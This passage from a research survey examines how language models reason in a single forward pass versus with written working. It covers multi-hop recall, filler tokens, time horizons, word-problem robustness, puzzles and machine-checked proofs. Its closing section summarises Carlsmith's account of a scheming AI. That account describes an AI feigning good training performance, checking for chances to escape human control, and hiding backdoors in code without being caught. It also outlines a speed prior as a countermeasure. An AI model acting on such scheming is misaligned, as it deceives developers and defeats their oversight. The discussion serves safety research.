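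A definition from complexity theory, which came up in the same discussions, makes the question more precise. Each circuit handles inputs of only one size, so a parallel method needs a different circuit for each size. The method counts as an algorithm if one short description generates all of these circuits. The tree of pairs qualifies because "combine with the result from twice as far back" generates the circuit for any number of moves. A trained network contains only one of these circuits, or an approximation to it, so it can fail on longer inputs even if its method has a short description.

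It is unclear whether a short description could generate OthelloGPT's rules for all lines and squares. The A4 rule would fit such a description if the network had equivalent rules for other edge squares, adjusted for where each line runs. The neurons would then implement separate copies of one general rule. A transformer may need these copies because it has to check every part of the board in the same pass. So far, researchers have catalogued the rules square by square but have not tested how far they can be compressed as a whole.

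## Multi-step questions answered without written working

Factual questions can also require a chain of steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Each recalled fact is a hop, and Texas, which connects them, is the bridge entity. A model that has to answer immediately ("no-CoT") must complete all the hops in one forward pass. Counting hops can therefore measure how many dependent steps a model completes, whereas the number of layers only gives an upper limit.

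### From Dallas to Austin through Texas

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and used an attribution graph to trace how it reached Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the second step must have used the model's internal representation of the state.

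The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The two cities often appear together in text, and a model can learn that association without representing the state. The swap shows that the two-step route outweighed the direct one in this case, but not how many other questions the model answers by association alone.

### Right answers that need only one hop

Associations between the words in a question and its answer make it hard to tell from the answer alone how many steps a model took. A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have first identified John Lennon, or it may have learned to associate the song with Yoko Ono from the many texts that mention both. It may also have guessed a common answer.

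Yang and colleagues tried to exclude these possibilities in *Do large language models perform latent multi-hop reasoning without exploiting shortcuts?* (2024). They discarded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could answer by guessing. When a model could recall both facts, the best models combined them in about 80 percent of cases if the bridge was a country, but in only about 5 percent if it was a year. The filter can't be perfect, because searching all of a large model's training text is very difficult.

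Balesni, Korbak and Evans (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then trained four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), to give the models a chance to learn how to answer such questions. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

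The four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate answer first. Without written working, all four performed at chance. The two models that could be checked more closely assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random answer to another test question.

### Why new facts don't combine

The order in which layers store facts doesn't seem to fully explain these failures. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread at random over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order, so layer order alone would leave accuracy near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only into the early layers and the second facts only into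 later ones. This didn't help, and neither did rewarding the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer.

The results were better when the models learned the facts in other ways:

| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without working |
|---|---|
| Both new, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both new, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both new, in the prompt | Above chance |
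| One new, one from its original training | About 20% |

The last row is the best evidence of real two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on only the first fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language. The second fact, who created that language, had to come from the model's earlier training. No text connects the fictional person with the creator, so the model had to combine the facts itself. It recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. If missing knowledge had been the only obstacle, it should have answered roughly 64 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, about three times as many as it did.

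Success with facts from the same document is weaker evidence, because a model trained on a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that several other studies found that models need training on multi-hop questions as well as on the single facts, and that they struggle to combine facts from different paragraphs.

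Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model trained on separate facts learns a representation of Hay that works for outputting the word but not as the input to another lookup. That alone doesn't explain why one natural fact is enough, which they leave to future work.

The idea that the second lookup starts too late has more support for natural facts. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues, who located the bridge entity in early layers and the second hop in later ones. Copying the internal state from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. In effect, the copy gave the model another run through layers it had already passed.

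### Two, three and four hops

Newer commercial models combine real-world facts more often. A January 2026 evaluation used questions that chain facts in ways ordinary text rarely does, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The number linking the two facts has no particular connection to Tesla or the element, so a direct association between them is unlikely. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would be right less than 5 percent of the time.

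| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens placed after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Missing knowledge explains little of this. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions without written working, but it knew 99.7 percent of the single facts and answered 96.8 percent of the two-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

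Gemini 3 Pro's best results, 60 percent on two-hop questions and 34 percent on three-hop questions, are about what we would expect if each additional link succeeded 60 percent of the time. At that rate, it would solve about a fifth of the four-hop questions, but its accuracy on them falls to near chance. This looks more like a limit on depth than a constant error rate per link, although the four-hop questions also combine different kinds of facts.

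The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. The evaluator started the model's reply for it, limited the length of the reply and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. The evaluator estimated a slightly less than 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

### Adding facts and chaining them

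A model can recall several facts at the same time if none of them depends on another. In the January 2026 evaluation, models were clearly better at adding N recalled facts than at following a chain of N facts, though the evaluator had expected a larger gap.

The most telling comparison adds one dependent step to a sum. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent of these right with filler tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent right when the prompt stated the question five times. Other questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. On these, accuracy fell to 36.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3 percent for Opus 4.5. Naming an element from its number is easy by itself, so the likely difficulty is that the model can't begin this lookup until it has the sum.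 (The second set of questions left out atomic numbers as terms of the sum, but the models did about equally well on sums with and without them.)

The wrong sums were often close. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total in 75 percent of cases, although the median total was 288. This resembles the rough estimates of size in Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has traced how Gemini 3 Pro produces its totals.

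Chains seem to be hard in large part because the model has to recall facts from memory. When the prompt contained a table of all the possible facts for each hop, and repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones. This doesn't prove that it took four steps in a row, because a network could also combine neighbouring tables in pairs, as it can combine moves of the three cups, and so follow four links in two rounds. It can't easily do the same with facts in memory, because it would have to retrieve whole tables before determining which entry it needs.

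### A chain of equations solved as one long sum

Equations allow a stricter test than facts, because the experimenter controls exactly which steps depend on which. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The training problems had up to five steps and used arithmetic modulo 23. When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network learned to solve all new problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99 percent of six-step problems and nearly 90 percent of seven-step problems.

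Activation patching showed that intermediate results moved from one equation to the next through the layers. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by limiting how far back attention could reach. With a reach of six tokens, the length of one equation, the network could no longer solve the problems. When attention could also reach the previous equation, accuracy recovered quickly. Ordinary training had therefore produced a serial method within a single forward pass.

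The outcome was different when they shuffled the equations in the training data. The network now solved only about 40 percent of five-step problems, whatever order the equations came in, and its success depended on one detail. The example above reduces to a single sum, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which a network can compute without working out a or b. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, the signs of 6 and 2 flip, and simply stringing the numbers together gives the wrong answer. The table shows the network's accuracy by how many equations subtract a variable, for problems with the equations in order:

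| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |

The network that used the step-by-step method varied only slightly in this way, even on seven-step problems, so subtracting a variable is not much harder in itself.

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations. The order of the equations made much less difference, as in the network trained on shuffled equations. These results suggest that the large models use the same shortcut, but Lin and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal activity, and all four models date from 2024.

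The conclusion that subtracted variables require true step-by-step reasoning is too strong. The sign of each number depends only on whether later steps subtract the running result an odd or even number of times, and a network can compute that in parallel. The models' difficulty therefore isn't simply that one forward pass has too few steps. The models seem to have learned a cruder method that works for most of the problems they have seen.

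### More room without more layers

Filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers. At each layer, a position can read only what earlier positions have computed in the layers below, so passing a result from one filler token to the next uses up layers. Written steps avoid this because the model feeds each one into a new pass. Going from 100 to 400 tokens adds only two elementary steps per layer, according to the formula from Sheffield and colleagues.

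GPT-4 gains nothing from filler, but Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports gains for many later models. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45 to 51 percent. Stating the problem five times or adding 300 words of lorem ipsum had the same effect. On random arithmetic with five to seven operations, stating the problem ten times raised accuracy from 47 to 60 percent.

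The effect varies. On the same arithmetic, repeating the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53 to 68 percent, but counting to 100 lowered it to 32 percent. Very long filler often reduces the gain. Describing the filler differently in the instructions made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, so filler is unlikely to work only as a hint about what kind of answer to give.

Brauer and colleagues looked at what happens at the filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. Some of the gains were large:

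| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in the name of a recalled place or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

With filler dots, the position that produces the answer attends less to the question and more to the dots, which attend to the question. For sums of two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact at the first few dots, the second fact at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

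To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues took a question that adds a number to one recalled fact. They replaced the information that later positions can read from the dots with that from a question about a different fact. On average, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. But the model gave that answer only 13 percent of the time, so part of the information still reaches the answer by other routes.

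The chain of equations shows most clearly that filler cannot replace written steps. Without filler, the intermediate values appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appear in the same order of layers but are spread across the filler dots. When the model writes out its working, each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler therefore seems to allow more parallel computation in a single pass without adding sequential steps. It may still help with chained questions because each lookup can succeed at more positions before the final layer.

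### How many minutes of human work?

Few real problems have a known number of hops, so another approach measures difficulty by how long people take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics without chain of thought, and found that this horizon had doubled every nine months. Opus 4.5 also supplied the human times, by estimating how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American school competition, would need.

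Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarize a broader study from June 2026 called *Think Fast*. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Human times came from existing data for some benchmarks, from small trials for others, and from Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for the rest. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that we can write as

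p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where p(t) is the share of tasks solved among those that take people a time t, h is the horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the share is one half.

They also measured difficulty without human times. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in a successful attempt.

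GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The time horizon had doubled every 373 days (95 percent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). An earlier METR study found a doubling time of 182 days for agentic software tasks, where models may reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

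The individual figures are rough. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from under a minute to about an hour. When the researchers used only benchmarks with measured human times, the doubling time was similar (349 days), but its interval widened to 166 to 1,883 days. Only one short-answer benchmark in the main analysis had typical times above half an hour. However, leaving out any single benchmark had little effect on the trend.

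Also, a person adds six numbers one at a time, while a model can add many of them at once. A horizon of three minutes of human work therefore doesn't mean that the model does three minutes' worth of sequential thinking.

### GPT-6 Astra

This set of benchmarks is now too easy for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the new test. The fitted curve put its horizon at 2.5 hours, but the curve is so flat (k = 0.28) that Astra would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about one minute.

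To get a more plausible figure, the evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One critic objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take two to four hours, so the data support only a figure above 8 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone is 30 minutes. *Think Fast* had projected about 7 minutes by 2028.

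Astra's horizon also varies widely between tasks, which a single figure does not show. It was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, where Astra solved 77 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent. It was 1.5 minutes on sudoku and 15 seconds on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. People often solve such puzzles by trying a number, following the consequences and going back if they reach a contradiction. That is hard to do in parallel, which may be why Astra does so much worse on them.

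Astra can follow longer chains than earlier models. In a benchmark of chained lookups, it made no mistakes with up to ten links, while GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent overall. In an informal test with 24 questions, mostly about facts, it did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name the airport of a certain capital bears, and the questions described the capital less and less directly:

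| Description of the capital | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The percentages come from 20 or 50 attempts at each question. The model may skip a hop between two closely associated things, such as Ulm and the Danube, but the steady fall in accuracy is what we would expect if it works through most of the added hops. Astra was right more than half the time with four and five hops, whereas no model in the January evaluation had clearly beaten chance with four.

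Astra's depth is reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone doesn't obviously explain the improvement. One hypothesis is that Astra runs some of its layers in a loop. If a model works out an intermediate answer too late to look up the next fact, a second pass through its early layers can give it another chance. Biran and colleagues achieved a similar effect by copying a state from a late layer back into an earlier one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Comparing the same model with and without the loop would help decide between the two explanations.

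## Word problems and puzzles solved with written working

When a model writes out its working, the limited depth of a single forward pass no longer explains its mistakes. If it fails on a slightly changed version of a familiar problem, it may be imitating solutions it has seen. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made this argument about school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*, suggesting that language models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

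Mirzadeh and colleagues started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only the four basic operations. The problems are public, so models may have seen them in training. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates in which the names and numbers could change, and generated 50 versions of each. They then tested 25 models, using prompts that included eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step.

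The harder versions of the problems have more clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $6 + $25 = $31. In the version with two more clauses, the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25 percent discount. The call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

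Other versions contain a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
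|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In the kiwi problem, the two models calculated correctly but turned a sentence into the wrong operation. A model would make this error if it had learned to subtract whenever a clause sets a few items apart from the rest. Written working gives a model more steps, but the model still has to choose each one, and it can use a shortcut to do so. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only behaviour, so they could not show that the models contain such a subtraction rule.

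### Chance and larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized that scores varied between the 50 sets of versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object that chance alone produces such variation. If a model solves each of N problems with probability p, the standard deviation of the number it solves is

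√(N · p · (1 − p))

If a model has an 0.8 chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores across 50 sets would then typically differ by about 18 points, so a gap of 12 is unremarkable.

The drop in average scores is also less clear than it looks. In Ivanova and colleagues' test, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The new versions also tend to have larger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template allows only 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, even if Phi-3.5-mini always chose the right operations, it would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of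 5.9 points.

In a later version of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner would solve either every version of a problem or none, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a matter of chance. This is reasonable for versions that change only the names, because the arithmetic stays the same. They accept that the results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions.

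Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The change was significant in eight models, and the larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2B's disappeared when the worked examples began by listing the given quantities, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of what each number refers to. Only Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were left with no explanation except learned patterns. Długosz and colleagues caution that confirming any of these causes would take activation patching or circuit tracing.

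### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

These objections don't explain the effect of irrelevant clauses, which Ivanova and colleagues found to be significant for every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, explains the effect by arguing that many such clauses are ambiguous and that the models reasonably try to use them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did the original study at Apple, which had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems for the rerun. On the full set, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, and on those problems the drop was at most 2 points. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets turn out to be worth two points instead of three, which a careful reader would take into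 account.

The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from 2024, so the small drop can't be due only to progress since then. However, a language model selected the clauses, and it may have discarded the ones that mislead language models. A second auditor kept 36 percent of the clauses instead of 12, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but that auditor was also a language model and could have made the same mistake.

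Ambiguity probably explains much of the drop in 2024, but some of the errors in the original study look like a cue triggering the wrong operation. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at current prices. The problem asks what he should pay now and mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The model o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90.

### A puzzle that doubles in length with every disk

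Several of the same researchers then tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), using four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The most discussed is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

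To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but doesn't make the next move harder to choose. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the circle of three. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

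| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Chance of a perfect solution with 1 error per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10 million | practically 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time when it could reason first. But the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to nearly zero with more disks. Their accuracy also collapsed on the other three puzzles as those got larger. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

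### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the models' failures on the design of the experiments. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a Tower of Hanoi solution with roughly 12 disks. In another person's test, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and gave keeping the answer short as the reason.

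Lawsen also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the study counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

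Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but they point out that most models already failed at the three-pair crossing, which takes 11 moves. The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks either, because the full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first error usually came around move 40.

Errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows, because a constant error rate doesn't fit these figures. One error every 40 moves is 2.5 percent per move, and at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

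Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solution programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can work through a problem. That is fair, but following the moves by hand tests something different from knowing the procedure. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, running without extended reasoning, failed the seven-disk puzzle (127 moves). Its first 22 moves were correct, but on move 23 it tried to move disk 5, although every odd-numbered move should move the smallest disk. It declared the puzzle finished after 63 moves, which is the right number for six disks.

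### A million moves without a mistake

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the main problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. One possible reason is that the position alone doesn't make the next move obvious. The model has to work out where the largest misplaced disk should go, then the next largest, and so on, and this chain gets longer with each added disk.

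Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got a different result on River Crossing when they used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is thus a poor measure of difficulty. Few sequences of moves solve the small puzzles, so the model has to search for one, whereas it can solve the long puzzle by repeating a simple routine.

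Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also attribute models' failures on longer versions of simple tasks to mistakes in execution. They found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when the text it is reading contains its earlier ones, and that reasoning before each answer reduces this effect. The effect could explain why further mistakes follow the first one in a solution, but it could explain an early first mistake only if the model had already made errors in its preliminary reasoning.

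Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed the long text. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In each call, they gave the model a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

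If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a million moves would almost certainly contain no error. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were not quite independent, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

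In preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. The model could evidently apply the rule in large puzzles as well as small ones, so the collapse in the earlier study probably had more to do with keeping track of a long solution. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the result doesn't show that a model could organize a long solution by itself.

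### Proofs that a computer can check

Research mathematics is a better test of whether models can do more than repeat familiar solutions, because unsolved problems have no existing solution to copy. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a prominent open conjecture in discrete geometry. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

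OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results by an internal version of Astra on ten open problems. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. According to Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026), OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade.

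These results show that language models can carry out long, novel reasoning. Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, so a model can't succeed with text that merely resembles a proof. A model also can't have recalled the solution to an open problem from its training data. *Faith and Fate* argues that errors accumulate, but this doesn't rule out such proofs, because a model can correct mistakes in its written reasoning.

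We can't tell from these results how often such attempts succeed, because, as Willison points out, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The ability isn't unique to Astra. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, later proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups. They had the advantage of working on a problem already known to be within reach.

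A weaker form of the pattern-matching account remains possible, in which every step of a new proof is a familiar move that the model recognizes as useful and only the combination is new. Much of human mathematics would also fit that description, so the account is informative only if it predicts which steps a model will get wrong, as the carry estimate does for long addition.

Lean can't determine whether a model used heuristics, because it checks the written argument and not the computation that produced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain carrying correctly although it had added 36 and 59 in another way. A model could also write a valid proof by choosing each line using heuristics, exact methods or both. Readers may not even be able to tell from the text which idea mattered most. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the ten papers describes routine setup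 at length but introduces its key technical step in passing, and that the Lean proof adds no understanding.

A model's internals would be easier to examine on altered word problems than on research proofs. Suppose one version of the kiwi problem has Oliver throw away five kiwis, and another describes five as small. A researcher could patch activity from the first version into the second just before the model writes its next operation. If the same components lead to subtraction in both versions, and respond mainly to the phrase "five of them", that would be direct evidence of a shortcut within written reasoning. If they respond to whether the kiwis are gone, the model is using the meaning of the sentence to choose the operation.

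## Do these cases show a preference for cheap parallel computation?

Within a single forward pass, the models in the eight cases mostly compute in parallel, whether their methods are exact or rough.

| Case | Exact or approximate | Serial or parallel | Beyond the training range | Main evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | Rough rules, mostly right answers | Parallel, in a few stages | Not tested | Patching and removing neurons | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
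| Two-digit addition | Exact last digit, rough size | Two parallel paths | Not tested on longer sums | Attribution graphs, suppression | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) |
| Addition as rotation | Exact in principle, noisy in practice | Parallel | Not tested | Fitted waves, patching, steering | GPT-J to Llama 3.1 8B (2021–2024) |
| Long addition | Reliable column sums, approximate carry | Parallel for each digit | More errors in longer sums | Error patterns, probes | Mistral-7B to GPT-5 (2023–2025) |
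| Multiplication | Exact in some small networks | Parallel where traced | GPT-3 failed on larger problems | Scores, one traced network | Two-layer networks to GPT-4 (up to 2025) |
| Changing states | Exact for permutations, rough for Othello | Parallel | Sharp drop on longer sequences | Probes, patching, removed neurons | Mostly small networks (2022–2026) |
| Multi-step questions | Approximate | Serial for a few hops | Chance on separately learned new facts | Mostly scores, some patching | GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra (2019–2026) |
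| Written working | Both | Serial in the text | Fails on larger puzzles, but proves new theorems | Answers and written steps | Phi-3-mini to Astra (2024–2026) |

Parallel computation is more common in these cases than approximation. The tree of pairs for permutations, for example, is parallel and exact. Some cases are serial. Claude 3.5 Haiku finds Texas before Austin, and the GPT-2 trained on equations in order passes each result to the next equation. Researchers have traced methods closely only in small or older models, and they know about the most capable models almost entirely from their answers.

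That parallel methods are common doesn't mean that training prefers them. The difference matters because of an argument about scheming.

### The argument from speed

A schemer does well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning this requires. The schemer has to work out that its distant aim is a reason to do well in training. It has to keep checking whether it could escape human control and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap. If it also sabotages its developers in the meantime, for instance by hiding backdoors in the code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first kind of reasoning is easy, but expects the checking to be harder under close monitoring and the sabotage harder still. Unlike an honest agent, who can report what happened, a liar has to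 invent details and keep them consistent.

A training process has a speed bias, or "speed prior", if it favours programs that use less computation. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a forum post, proposes using such a bias deliberately, so that training is less likely to select programs that spend computation on deceptive planning. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes how this might work. A deceptive model has to keep track of its developers' intended goal as well as its own while doing the task, and a strong speed bias might "squeeze out" this extra thinking. The same post includes the rebuttal that, with large models and varied tasks, training would select for simplicity as well as speed.

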